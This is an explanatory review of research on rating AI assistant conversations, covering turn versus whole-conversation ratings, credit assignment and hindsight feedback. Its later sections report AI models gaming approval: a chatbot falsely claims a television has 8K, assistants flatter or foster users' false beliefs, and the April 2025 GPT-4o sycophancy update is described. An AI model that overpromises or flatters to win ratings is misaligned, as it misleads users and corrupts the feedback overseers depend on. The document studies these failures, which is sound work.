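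Later projects show that rating time depends heavily on the interface and the task. In the recommender study *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access*, each label took only eight seconds. With about 15 labels per conversation and three workers for each, turn and whole-conversation ratings together took roughly six minutes of paid work per conversation. For *F-Actor* (2026), a study of spoken conversation, 12 computer scientists each rated 60 whole dialogues on coherence and on faithfulness to a given story. They took 56 minutes on average, or less than a minute per dialogue.

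Language models have made turn labels far cheaper. In *SODA-EVAL*, Mendonça, Trancoso and Lavie (2024) paid just under one cent per reply for GPT-4's assessments and estimated that a person at $15 an hour would cost 30 cents per reply. Human annotators accepted 86% of GPT-4's judgments about which faults a reply had. At these prices, people's time may be better spent checking the model's labels and making the judgments it can't.

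### Do good turns make a good conversation?

If turn ratings could be combined into a verdict on the whole conversation, nobody would need to collect both. The obvious rule is to average them, but the choice of rule can change the verdict completely. Suppose an assistant gives four replies and a rater scores them 5, 5, 1 and 5. The mean is 4, which sounds like a good conversation. The minimum is 1, which sounds like a disaster. A late-weighted mean that counts the first reply once, the second twice, the third three times and the fourth four times gives

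(1×5 + 2×5 + 3×1 + 4×5) / 10 = 3.8

Moving the bad reply shows what each rule assumes:

| Rule | 1, 5, 5, 5 | 5, 5, 1, 5 | 5, 5, 5, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Minimum | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Late-weighted mean | 4.6 | 3.8 | 3.4 |
| Last reply only | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Average of the worst and the last | 3.0 | 3.0 | 1.0 |

Mendonça and colleagues argue for the minimum because they consider it unreasonable to call a conversation good if it contains a critical error. Suppose the third reply in the tenant's conversation is the letter with the guessed thirty-day deadline. If the tenant sends it and the landlord's lawyer points out that no such deadline exists, the three excellent replies around it don't help much.

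The drawback is that almost every long conversation contains a weak reply, so using the minimum tends to give longer conversations lower scores. When Mendonça and colleagues scored each of their 10,000 machine-written dialogues by its lowest-rated reply, most scored 2, although GPT-4 had rated about 80% of the replies highly. The number of replies explains much of this. About 8% of replies scored 2, so even if these were scattered at random, a dialogue of 12 replies would have a 65% chance of containing at least one, compared with 29% for a dialogue of four.

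It also ignores repair. *Toward More Accurate and Generalizable Evaluation Metrics for Task-Oriented Dialogs* (Komma et al., 2023) gives the example of a user who asks a voice assistant for the Giants score. The assistant reports on the New York football team. The user says they meant the San Francisco baseball team and gets the right information at once. The first reply failed, but the conversation went well. People often misunderstand and correct each other in this way.

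Such repair was unlikely in Mendonça and colleagues' dialogues, because one language model wrote both sides in a single pass. They acknowledge that a real person would probably point out a major mistake instead of carrying on. So the minimum score may work better when nobody notices the mistake than when the user catches it. The scores are 5, 5, 1 and 5 in both cases, so any formula that uses only those numbers gives both conversations the same result.

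*Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) shows how often people forgive a bad turn. Of the replies that were not relevant, 43% were in conversations that people found satisfactory overall, compared with 96% of relevant replies.

### Which rule comes closest to people's verdicts

Komma and colleagues at Amazon tested several rules for combining turn scores into a judgment of the whole conversation. Trained annotators read complete conversations with a voice assistant, scored each turn, and then rated each conversation from 1 to 5. The researchers counted a rating of 3 or lower as bad. They then took turn scores from existing software that estimates how likely each turn is to have failed, combined them by each rule, and again used F1 to measure how well each rule found the bad conversations.

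| Rule | F1, 714 conversations of familiar kinds | F1, 105 conversations about shopping |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of all turns | 0.66 | 0.52 |
| Late-weighted mean | 0.72 | 0.51 |
| Last turn only | 0.75 | 0.31 |
| Bad if either the mean or the last turn is bad | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Model trained on whole-conversation ratings | 0.81 | 0.60 |

On familiar kinds of conversation, averaging the turn ratings missed 46% of the conversations that annotators had called bad, presumably because good turns raised the average. Giving later turns more weight helped, and using only the last turn helped more. But the last-turn rule did poorly on questions about products for sale, a kind of conversation the trained model had not seen, so a rule that works for one use of an assistant may not work for another.

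Komma and colleagues got the best results by training a model on 2,855 conversations that people had rated as a whole. It beat the best simple rule by only four points on familiar conversations and nine on shopping. This suggests that a developer could buy a few thousand whole-conversation ratings to learn how to combine turn scores, then use cheap turn scores for the remaining conversations. Software produced the turn scores in this test, so it doesn't show how well human turn ratings would combine. The comparison also left out the rule of using the lowest turn score.

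### Why the end counts for more

Smith and colleagues also found that marks on later turns generally contributed more to people's own ratings of a conversation. Workers had marked every reply and then rated the conversation from 1 to 5, so the researchers could run a regression, a calculation that estimates how much each turn's marks contributed to the final rating.

They suggest a recency effect, in which the latest information weighs most in a judgment. Psychologists have also found a primacy effect, in which first impressions shape the overall judgment. Together, the two effects give the beginning and end of a series more weight than the middle. The recency effect is stronger when people judge immediately, while the last items are still fresh. Most studies ask for a conversation rating at that point, so the same user might weigh the turns differently a day later.

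According to the peak-end rule, a related idea from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and his colleagues, people remember an experience mainly by its most intense moment and its end, and largely ignore how long it lasted. In one trial of their 1993 experiment, people held a hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. In another, they did the same and then kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed slightly. Most chose to repeat the longer trial, although it included all the pain of the shorter one and more. Applied to 5, 5, 1 and 5, with the 1 as the most intense moment, the rule gives the average of the 1 and the final 5, which is 3.

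Nobody has shown that this rule describes ratings of AI assistants, and weighting the last turns heavily isn't necessarily a bias. Conversations with a goal tend to succeed or fail near the end. In Komma and colleagues' data, the annotators' overall ratings correlated at 0.86 with whether the user had completed the goal. Those annotators could see the full transcript, so forgetting probably doesn't explain why the last turn predicted their ratings so well. The first turns of Smith and colleagues' chats were mostly greetings, which perhaps deserved little weight.

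The point at which a user stops may also be informative. In *Towards Better Understanding of User Satisfaction in Open-Domain Conversational Search* (Chu, Ai and colleagues, 2022), 51 people looked up things they really wanted to know by chatting with human helpers who played an AI system. The researchers then estimated satisfaction with the whole conversation from ratings of its turns, using a model of when users continue and when they end the chat. With turn ratings from outside annotators, this worked significantly better than the simpler methods tested.

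### The course of the conversation

Whether a conversation gets better or worse as it goes on may matter as much as any single turn. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (Gooding and Grefenstette, 2025) studies about 2,100 conversations with a recent assistant. Users had rated these conversations from very dissatisfied to very satisfied. The method turns each message into a point in a space where messages with similar meanings lie close together, then analyzes the conversation's path through that space rather than its text.

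Satisfaction was highest when a poor first reply preceded a steady conversation, and lowest when a good first reply preceded an erratic one. Gooding and Grefenstette call the second pattern a broken promise. A mean of turn ratings can't capture this effect, because it is the same in any order. In casual chats, the two researchers found signs that one very fitting reply could raise satisfaction with the whole conversation, much as the peak-end rule would predict. Longer conversations got lower ratings, by about 0.08 points per turn, though this may be because people keep talking when they haven't got what they need.

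These measurements are very different from human turn ratings. A first reply is "poor" here if its meaning is far from that of the user's first message, so a useful clarifying question could count as poor. The researchers also chose these patterns by searching many pairs of signals for the largest effects, which tends to find some that would be smaller in new data.

Even so, the signals contained information that was hard to get from the text alone. Given two conversations with different ratings, a model that used only the path picked the higher-rated one 68% of the time. A language model that read the full transcript was right 70% of the time, and the two combined were right 80% of the time.

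Turn ratings are the natural way to see how quality changes over a conversation, but averaging them can hide the change. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) compared replies from a language model with replies written by people. On five of six qualities, including overall quality, the average ratings did not differ significantly. But ratings of the model's replies fell over the conversation, while those of the human replies rose slightly. The averages alone would have hidden this problem, which would presumably grow in longer conversations.

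### Do the older results hold for current assistants?

No one seems to have repeated either of the 2022 comparisons with current assistants, but there is reason to expect different results. Turn choices did best against a chatbot whose replies made no sense in context, and that fault has become rare. Mendonça and colleagues found almost no irrelevant replies in 100 dialogues written by GPT-3.5, while 48% of the replies in Finch and colleagues' data had a relevance problem. Contradictions were about as common in both, at 14% and 15%.

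A rater must remember earlier turns to spot a contradiction, and a faulty reply can make later ones harder to judge. Mendonça and colleagues' annotators struggled to rate replies that followed a flawed one, so the researchers gave them only the first flawed reply in each dialogue. Choosing between isolated replies is probably less informative about current assistants than it was about the Reddit model. This is a guess about a trend, because GPT-3.5 is itself an old model by now.

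The relative costs have probably also changed, because replies have become much longer. Reading ten 300-word replies takes about 12 minutes at an ordinary pace for either kind of rating. If each turn score then takes eight seconds, scoring all ten adds little more than a minute, so it would make sense to ask anyone who has read a whole conversation for both kinds of rating. Asking for the overall rating first would keep the turn scores from influencing it, as Hosking and colleagues' list of errors influenced their raters' overall scores. Sampling a single turn from each of many long conversations could be the most expensive design, because raters would have to read the conversation up to that turn to give one score.

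Some recent projects, such as *InterMT*, combine turn ratings with whole-conversation ratings. *Measuring Semantic Progress in Multi-turn Dialogue via Information Gain* (2026) describes an automatic method, TD-EVAL, that scores turns before judging the dialogue, and reports that it matched human preferences better on tests with well-defined tasks. Smith and colleagues had less success when they mixed their two kinds of comparison. When they used one turn choice for every five comparisons of conversations that chatbots had with themselves, raters preferred BlenderBot to the Reddit model 69% of the time, compared with 93% for turn choices alone.

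Recent agreement figures don't settle whether ratings of single turns or whole conversations are more reliable. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators gave the same label to about 25% of turns. In *Learning an Efficient Multi-Turn Dialogue Evaluator from Multiple LLM Judges* (2025), all five gave the same overall rating to 45% of whole dialogues. These figures aren't directly comparable because the two projects used different conversations, questions and annotators. In comparisons within a single study, *SafeTutors* found slightly higher agreement on single turns, and Finch and colleagues found similar agreement at both levels.

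For assistants that carry out tasks, quality ratings of turns and of whole conversations may both miss what matters most, which is whether the task got done. *ToolTurns* (2026) tested agents that use software tools over several requests from a user. A language model scored five aspects of dialogue quality and also judged whether the agent had completed the task. The agents' ranking by dialogue quality had a correlation of only 0.23 with their ranking by completion, and every agent completed fewer than two in five dialogues. People agreed with the language model more closely on completion (kappa 0.68) than on quality (weighted kappa 0.53). Where someone can check whether the task got done, a developer may learn more from that check than from more quality ratings of either kind.

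## Can people tell which turn caused the result?

Checking whether a task got done doesn't show which turn was responsible. If the tenant never gets the deposit back, the cause could be the guessed deadline, the furious tone, or a question the assistant failed to ask. Researchers use the term "credit assignment" for the problem of dividing credit and blame among the turns. Turn ratings help only if raters judge how much a reply changed the chances of success, and a reply can look good without improving those chances.

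### Reward and advantage

Reinforcement learning has separate terms for these two judgments. A reply's reward is its immediate worth. Its advantage is how much better the final result is likely to be with this reply than with whatever the assistant would usually have said:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Here s is the situation (the conversation so far) and a is the action (the reply). Q(s, a) is the expected result if the assistant gives that reply and then carries on as usual. V(s) is the expected result before the assistant has picked a reply, so it is the average of Q over all the replies the assistant might give, weighted by how likely each one is. A(s, a) is the advantage.

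Suppose the tenant asks when the landlord has to return the deposit. The assistant can answer directly with a guessed deadline or ask where the flat is. Raters score the direct answer 0.7 out of 1 and the question 0.5. But the tenant recovers the deposit 40% of the time after the direct answer and 80% of the time after the question. If the assistant is equally likely to give either reply, V is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.6.

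| Reply | Rating | Chance of success (Q) | Advantage (Q − V) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 0.7 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| Clarifying question | 0.5 | 0.8 | +0.2 |

The rating picks the wrong reply. An assistant trained on such ratings would learn to give the answer that fails more often.

A reply's advantage also depends on the assistant that gives it. If the assistant learns to ask the question 90% of the time, V rises to 0.76 and the question's advantage shrinks to 0.04, although asking it still leads to success just as often. If the assistant ignores what the tenant tells it, the question will lead to success less than 80% of the time. To judge the advantage, a rater has to predict how well this particular assistant will use the answer.

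Choosing between two replies at the same point removes one of these difficulties. V is the same for both replies and cancels out, so the question scores 0.4 higher than the other reply no matter how often the assistant usually asks it. But the rater still has to predict what would follow each reply.

### Which of the two do people express?

Methods for learning from human choices usually assume that someone comparing two short stretches of behaviour adds up the rewards in each and tends to prefer the higher total. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that this describes people badly in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022). For example, in a game where the player loses one point per step until reaching a goal, a player who takes two steps towards the goal loses two points, and so does a player who takes two steps away from it. The totals are equal, but the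 player who walked away must also walk back, and will finish four points worse off. Most people would presumably prefer the steps towards the goal.

Knox and colleagues propose that people go by regret instead, which is how far behaviour falls short of the best possible. Regret is the advantage with its sign reversed, if V stands for the best result still achievable instead of the usual one. In the deposit example the best achievable chance is 0.8, so the direct answer has a regret of 0.4 and the question has none. Where actions have predictable results, the regret of a stretch of behaviour is

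regret = V(start) − (rewards collected + V(end))

Someone who judges behaviour by regret therefore considers the situation it leads to as well as the reward it earns along the way.

To test this, the researchers taught people a delivery game in which a van earned $50 for reaching its destination, lost $50 for hitting a sheep, and paid small costs for driving. Each player then compared 40 to 50 pairs of short clips. After excluding people who had misunderstood the game, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 people. They scored each theory by its average loss, which is lower when the theory gives a higher probability to the choices people made. Guessing scored 0.69, adding up rewards 0.62, and regret 0.57.

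Regret predicted people's choices only slightly better than adding up rewards did. The probability assigned to the choices people actually made was roughly 57% under regret and 54% under adding up rewards, so both theories left most of the variation unexplained. The more robust finding may be that people cared about where the van ended up even when the researchers held the difference in rewards constant. They looked ahead, at least in a game with a visible map and rules they had just practised.

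### Feedback depends on what people expect

Another problem with rating one action at a time is that the baseline moves. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017), online workers trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing forbidden squares. They rated every step on a slider from −50 (punishment) to +50 (praise). In the first two rounds the dog behaved badly, passably or well, depending on the group. In the third round every dog took the same safe but roundabout route. The table shows the average feedback on the first step of that route, along with the feedback we would expect if people judged the step against the dog's usual behaviour and if they judged it against the best route.

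| Dog's earlier behaviour | Average feedback | Expected, against usual behaviour | Expected, against the best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crossed forbidden squares | +9.8 | Positive | Negative |
| Took the roundabout route | −18.3 | Zero | Negative |
| Took the best route | −10.8 | Negative | Negative |

People who had seen the dog do worse praised the same step that everyone else punished. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that human feedback resembles an advantage more than a reward. That seems right, but neither version of the advantage fits all three rows. If people judged a dog against its own past, one that repeated its usual route should have received feedback of about zero, but it was punished. Perhaps its trainers had lost patience or were trying to push it to improve.

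If people rate assistants in the same way, their ratings will drift as assistants get better. Someone used to a clumsy chatbot might give a reply a 5, while someone used to a good one might give the same reply a 3. A developer who treated both ratings as fixed measures of quality would conclude that quality had fallen. MacGlashan and colleagues also see a benefit, which is that people can praise a half-right action while it is still an improvement and stop once the learner can do better. Their training method treats each piece of feedback as an advantage, and they used it to teach a robot five behaviours.

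The preferences raters express also depend on what researchers ask them. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) tested three ways to make people's choices follow a particular theory of preference: showing them the calculated regret or total reward of each clip, training them to follow the theory, and changing only the wording of the question. Showing people either number brought their choices closer to the theory that used it. Changing the wording also helped, though the effect was statistically significant only for some theories in some settings. For chat data, changing the wording would be easier than showing regret, since nobody can calculate in advance the regret of a response such as a letter to a landlord.

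### What happens if developers misread the labels

Developers trained ChatGPT and other chat assistants of its time to maximise the score of the next reply, ignoring the scores of later replies. This looks short-sighted. If the scores measure a reply's immediate value, the assistant will give the tenant the direct answer.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) offers a more favourable reading. If raters choose by advantage, the reward model learns advantages, even if its makers call them rewards. An advantage already includes the reply's effect on the rest of the conversation, so picking the highest-scoring next reply is correct. The training data and code are the same under both readings, which differ only in what the raters were judging.

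Knox and colleagues think their reading helps explain why such training worked so well. But the only human evidence for it comes from the delivery game, and their new experiments used simulated preferences in small grid worlds. Zhang, Knox and Choi suspect that raters undervalue clarifying questions in chat, which would count against that reading there. The reading could hold for the game and the suspicion for chat, since a collision with a sheep on a map is much easier to foresee than what a tenant will say next.

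Misreading the labels can do harm when a developer adds up scores over a whole conversation. People's choices determine only the differences between scores, so every score could be a point too high or a point too low. This doesn't affect which reply the assistant picks next. But if training rewards the total, an extra point per reply encourages the assistant to prolong the conversation, and a missing point encourages it to stop early.

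Knox and colleagues saw this happen in their grid worlds. In 1,080 trials, they compared acting directly on the learned advantages with treating them as rewards to add up. The results differed in 75. In 73 of these, the difference was in the direction they had predicted from whether the task had a natural end and whether the agent could gain points by going in circles.

### Finding the step that broke a task

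Even raters who try to judge a turn by its effect on the result may not be able to. In the closest direct test, people search the records of failed AI agent runs for the step that caused the failure. In *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026), 22 computer science students did this for tasks such as fixing software and planning trips. They looked for the earliest step to introduce a decisive error that nothing later repaired.

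One run shows why it is hard to tell which turn caused a result. At step 73 of 223, an agent planning a trip on a $1,200 budget started recording nightly prices as totals for two nights. It later chose a flat listed at $317, and a checking agent approved the budget. Near the end, another agent corrected a sum in the budget for food and activities but left the price of the flat unchanged. At the correct price for two nights, the flat and flights alone came to $1,230, which was over budget. The reference answer gives step 73 as the cause, but a reader could also blame the checker that missed the mistake.

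For 294 of the runs, at least two students worked independently, which gave 310 pairs of answers. The students also named the agent they held responsible, such as the planner or the checker.

| | Pairs | Same step | Within five steps | More than 20 steps apart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 310 | 40.3% | 50.3% | 38.1% |
| Blamed the same agent | 205 | 59.0% | 67.3% | 24.4% |
| Blamed different agents | 105 | 3.8% | 17.1% | 64.8% |

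Agreement of 40.3% is poor for trained people who typically spent 30 to 40 minutes on each run, though it is far above chance. The runs averaged 156 steps, so two people picking steps at random would almost never agree, and correcting for chance would lower the figure only a little, to perhaps 0.4. Of the 185 pairs who chose different steps, only 31 chose steps within five of each other. Most of the others had probably understood the failure differently.

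Practice may help. In a trial round on 100 other runs, pairs chose the same step only 24.7% of the time. Zhang and colleagues then improved how the students searched the records and noted their evidence, without changing the definition of a cause. But the later round used different runs, which may have been easier.

Most conversations are far shorter than these runs, which should make the search easier. But the agents had a fixed task and an automatic check that showed they had failed, while a conversation may have no agreed goal, and the user helps to steer it. If the tenant never mentions needing a reference, it isn't clear that any of the assistant's turns caused the trouble with the old landlord. The students also had to find only one decisive error, whereas training an assistant by advantage would require estimating how much every turn helped or hurt, in successful conversations as well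 as failed ones. That is harder, which is one reason developers are interested in computing turn credit from outcomes instead.

### Causes, or just long records?

Other studies of agents have found much higher agreement about individual steps. Ning, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *When Actions Go Off-Task*, asked whether each action of a computer-using agent served the user's request. Kahlon, Rom and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation*, asked whether a phone agent should consult the user before its next step. In *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), annotators reviewed failed coding runs and marked, among other things, the decisive error and the first visible sign of trouble.

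| Study | What annotators judged | Length of records | Agreement (kappa) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ning and colleagues | Whether an action is off task | About 4 labelled steps on average | 0.84 |
| Kahlon and colleagues | Whether a step needs the user | 4.7 steps on average | 0.64 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Key facts about a coding failure | 27 steps (median) | 0.78 to 0.94 |

One explanation is that people agree about visible faults but disagree about causes. An annotator can see that an action is off task just by comparing it with the user's request. Ning and colleagues' definition allows actions that are inefficient or that fail, so annotators didn't have to work out what would have happened otherwise. They would have to imagine the run without a step to call that step the cause of a failure.

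The length of the records could instead explain the difference. A student who reads 156 steps can easily miss the important one, and the records in the first two rows of the table are much shorter. Ning and colleagues' task was also easy because one annotator had already removed uninformative steps, and many of the off-task actions came from successful attacks or from deviations that the researchers had planted.

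Length can't be the whole explanation, because Kahlon and colleagues found only moderate agreement on records of fewer than five steps. Their annotators chose between asking the user and going ahead, almost the same choice as in the deposit example. They called for a question at about 6% of steps. If both annotators did so equally often, a kappa of 0.64 means that when one wanted to ask, the other agreed about two times in three. When both wanted to ask, their questions always meant the same thing. So they could see what was missing but disagreed about whether it was worth interrupting the user to ask. A timer's length is clearly worth asking about and its name is not, but many cases fall in between.

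Results from *ATBench* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of unsafe agent behaviour, also contradict the simple version of the first explanation, that causes are always harder to judge than visible faults. Three graduate students classified 50 short records from the benchmark, where records average nine turns. They matched the reference answer 84.7% of the time on where the risk first came from, 84.7% on the harm that resulted, and only 67.3% on what the agent had done wrong. Under that explanation, they should have done worst on the source of the risk.

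But these students chose from a list of causes and didn't have to locate a step. The list had eight kinds of source and 14 kinds of misbehaviour, some of which overlap, so part of the gap comes from the categories. The software that generated the records also inserted the risks by design, which probably made their sources easier to recognise than those of the accidental errors in LongRCA Bench.

In the coding study, annotators looked for decisive errors in records of moderate length and agreed very well. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it could have been, because both worked from labels that Claude Opus 4.6 had drafted. If each kept the draft's label 90% of the time, they would agree on at least 80% of the labels even if they never made the same correction. The high kappas may therefore partly reflect the draft's influence on both annotators.

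Zhang and colleagues don't break down the students' agreement by run length. They report how well six automatic methods found the reference step, and all six did best on the shortest runs. Among the longer runs, accuracy didn't fall steadily with length, and these runs came from different kinds of tasks. These results suggest that length matters somewhat, at least for automatic methods.

The evidence fits a mix of the two explanations. Agreement seems to be high when the record contains everything annotators need and they have a clear rule to apply. It falls when they have to weigh something the record doesn't show, such as whether a user would mind an interruption or whether a run would otherwise have succeeded. It falls further when records are long, because there are more steps to blame. Researchers could separate the effects with an experiment that none of these studies ran, giving people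 short and long versions of the same failed runs and asking half the people to find the off-task steps and the other half to find the cause.

### Judging a step before the end is known

The annotators who looked for causes knew that the run had failed and could read it to the end. Someone who rates a reply as it arrives has neither advantage. In the coding failures, the decisive error typically came at step 7 and the first visible sign of trouble at about step 16. In one run, a command to enter the project folder failed silently at step 2, and the agent built a whole website in the wrong place before an error message revealed the problem at step 23.

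To test how much someone could notice during a run, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the beginning of each run and asked whether the run had already passed the point after which the agent never recovered. Its positive judgments were right 82% of the time, but it identified at most 28.8% of the runs that had passed that point. Without the detailed task requirements, it identified only 18.2%. People might do better than this model, but they would face the same lack of information.

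Mistakes that are visible at the time can also mislead a rater. In the same study, 71% of the successful runs contained at least one error that the agent recovered from. A rater who marked down every error would have blamed many steps that did no lasting harm.

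## Do people approve turns that they later regret?

Someone who rates a reply before seeing its consequences can also be too generous. The rating depends partly on what the person expects to happen next, and the reply can shape that expectation. For example, a tenant who reads that landlords must return deposits within thirty days will expect the money by then and rate the reply highly, even if the assistant guessed the deadline.

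Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, treat an immediate rating as an expected value. The rater weighs how good each possible consequence would be by how likely it seems after reading the reply:

immediate rating = sum of (how likely a consequence now seems × how good it would be)

People give a hindsight rating after seeing the consequences, so what happened takes the place of the forecast.

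Suppose a tenant is offered letters asking for a deposit back and rates each reply by its expected result, where getting the deposit back counts as 1 and not getting it back counts as 0. A candid reply correctly says that letters like its own work about 60% of the time, so the tenant rates it 0.6. A bolder reply insists that the landlord has no choice, so the tenant puts the chance at 95% and rates it 0.95, although its letter works only half the time. If tenants rated the replies after learning the outcome, the ratings would average 0.6 for the candid reply and 0.5 for the bolder one.

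Raters who make this kind of mistake always favour the reply that promises more, so an assistant trained on their ratings learns to promise more. Liang and colleagues see this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it.

They also prove a limit on the error that remains if a rater waits. If each step into the future matters γ times as much as the step before, and the best and worst possible steps differ by w, then the consequences still to come after N steps can change a comparison by at most

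γ^(N+1) × w / (1 − γ)

With weekly steps, γ = 0.9 and w = 1, the limit is 7.3 after two weeks, when the tenant has the money and would rate the letter highly. It falls to 1.1 after twenty weeks, around the time the old landlord refuses to write a reference. The limit shrinks only because later consequences count for less, so it doesn't help someone who cares as much about next year as about next week.

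### A shopping test with consequences

Each rating would take months to collect, and letting people act on bad advice just to see how they feel about it would be hard to justify. Liang and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate the consequences. The simulation must be independent of what the assistant told the user, so that the assistant gains nothing by exaggerating.

They tested the idea on chatbots that help people shop, choose a restaurant or pick an online course. In the shopping version, a customer sees three products, such as televisions, but not their features. The chatbot has the full list of features. The customer needs a certain feature, such as 8K resolution, and sometimes also wants the lowest price.

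The training labels came from a language model, Llama-3.1-70B, playing the customer, not from people. It talked to the chatbots of two shops, bought something or left, and picked the shop whose service it preferred. It picked straight away for one set of labels, but for the other it first learned whether the product it had bought had the required feature. The researchers collected 10,000 training comparisons for each task and trained small chatbots on one kind of label or the other.

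They scored each visit by its actual outcome for the customer. Buying a product without the required feature scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. For a suitable product, the score was the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid, so the cheapest suitable product scored 1.

With immediate labels, the simulated customers' satisfaction with a chatbot built on Llama 2 reached 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the average real score fell to −0.71. An average that low means that at least 71% of the customers bought something that lacked the feature they needed. With hindsight labels, satisfaction was lower, at 0.41, but the real score rose to 0.18. The real score was still 0.12 when the small chatbot's own model simulated the consequences, so the simulation apparently doesn't have to be very accurate.

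In one conversation, the customer wanted the cheapest television with 8K resolution. The chatbot trained on immediate labels recommended one for $1,010 and claimed it had 8K, although its list didn't specify the resolution. The customer bought it. The chatbot trained on hindsight labels correctly recommended a television for $1,438.

Liang and colleagues then tested two chatbots built on Llama 3, one trained on each kind of label. Each of 200 people talked to one chatbot, using questions and replies prepared in advance, decided whether to buy, and rated the service from 1 to 5. Buyers then learned whether the product met their requirement. Everyone rated the service again, and buyers chose whether to keep or return the product. The researchers used this choice to measure regret.

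| Chatbot trained on | Immediate rating | Rating in hindsight | Real score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate labels | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight labels | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings differed by only 0.05, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size, so a developer who had only those ratings would have concluded that the two chatbots were equally good. Once people knew the consequences, the gap was more than one point in the other direction.

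People gave the immediate rating at the end of the interaction, after they had asked their questions and made a decision. It was much closer to a whole-conversation label than to a turn-level label, but it still failed. So the timing of the rating is a problem, in addition to any weakness of rating single turns.

The experiment was well suited to showing the benefit of hindsight because one hidden fact decided whether a purchase was good, and buyers learned it within minutes. The buyers also had no money at stake, and people spending their own money might have checked the product page first. The size of the effect probably wouldn't carry over to a dispute with a landlord, where the outcome doesn't reliably show whether a letter was good.

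The training labels came from a simulated customer, and people might have chosen differently. Liang and colleagues showed 10 of the training scenarios to 30 people each, and the majority preferred the same shop as the model in all 10. That is encouraging, but a model that matched the majority in only three-quarters of scenarios would still match it in all 10 about one time in 18.

People can also miss bad advice in hindsight, because they see the consequences of their choice but seldom those of the alternatives. In another conversation, the customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. The chatbot trained on hindsight labels recommended one for $950, called it the only suitable option, and did not mention a suitable one for $770. The customer got adjustable racks and so had no reason to complain.

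*Proactive Service Agents* (2026), a survey of assistants that offer help without being asked, describes a similar problem. When a user rejects a poor suggestion, the developer gets a label, but when the assistant stays silent, nobody records whether the user needed help. Training on visible acceptance therefore favours moments when people find it easy to say yes, and may neglect people who would have benefited more.

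### Approval in real conversations with Claude

Real users rarely get as clear an answer as the shoppers did. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined how users rated conversations that could weaken their judgment. The assistant might encourage a false belief, make moral judgments for the user, or take over decisions that depend on the user's values, for example by writing every message to a partner. Transcripts seldom show what a user values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm.

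Claude Opus 4.5 classified the conversations. In a check against human labels, more than 95% of its severity ratings were within one level of the person's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, severe potential to distort beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of a sample of 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025.

To study approval, Sharma and colleagues used a separate sample of over 500,000 interactions that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. The table compares the share of thumbs-up in each group with the average for the whole sample.

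| What the classifier found | Share of thumbs-up |
|---|---|
| Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms | Above average |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | Above average |
| Signs that the user had made a moral judgment that wasn't their own | Well below average |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | Well below average |

The first result was similar across subjects, so the explanation can't just be that people who discuss relationships rate more generously than people who write code. The result is consistent with the controlled studies in which people preferred replies that agreed with them.

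Where the advice had already affected the user, the ratings seem to depend on whether the user had noticed the harm. Users who had sent relatives or former partners messages that Claude had drafted often regretted it immediately and felt the messages hadn't sounded like them. Users who had come to believe in elaborate conspiracies mostly kept believing in them, even though some had ended relationships or lost money as a result.

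The low ratings are partly circular, because the classifier used expressions of regret as a sign that someone had acted against their values. The high ratings for false beliefs are not circular, and they show that a later rating helps only if the user discovers what went wrong. If the landlord pays, the tenant may never learn that the thirty-day deadline doesn't exist.

These ratings also can't show which reply a user liked. Sharma and colleagues treat each thumbs-up or thumbs-down as a rating of the entire conversation, and they don't know how the same users would have rated a more careful assistant. Users who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't.

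The researchers then tested whether a preference model, which plays the same role as a reward model, would pass the users' apparent preferences on to an assistant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 replies to each of 360 invented prompts, selected because they tended to draw out replies that took over the user's judgment. The replies rated highest by a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies included about as many worrying ones as a random selection would have, so the model didn't make the problem much worse but didn't reduce it much either.

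### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that gave users' immediate approval more influence over training. ChatGPT's training combined several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users liked the replies. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, including to how the model used memory and recent data, together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

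An invented example shows how an added signal can do this. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal scores them 0.5 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up a share t of the total, then

honest reply = 0.8 − 0.3t

flattering reply = 0.5 + 0.4t

The honest reply scores higher until t reaches about 43%, after which the flattering one does. The primary signal still rates the honest reply higher, but it no longer determines the result. OpenAI's post doesn't give the real weights. Several small changes could each look harmless but together push the total past such a point, which fits the company's observation that each change had seemed beneficial on its own.

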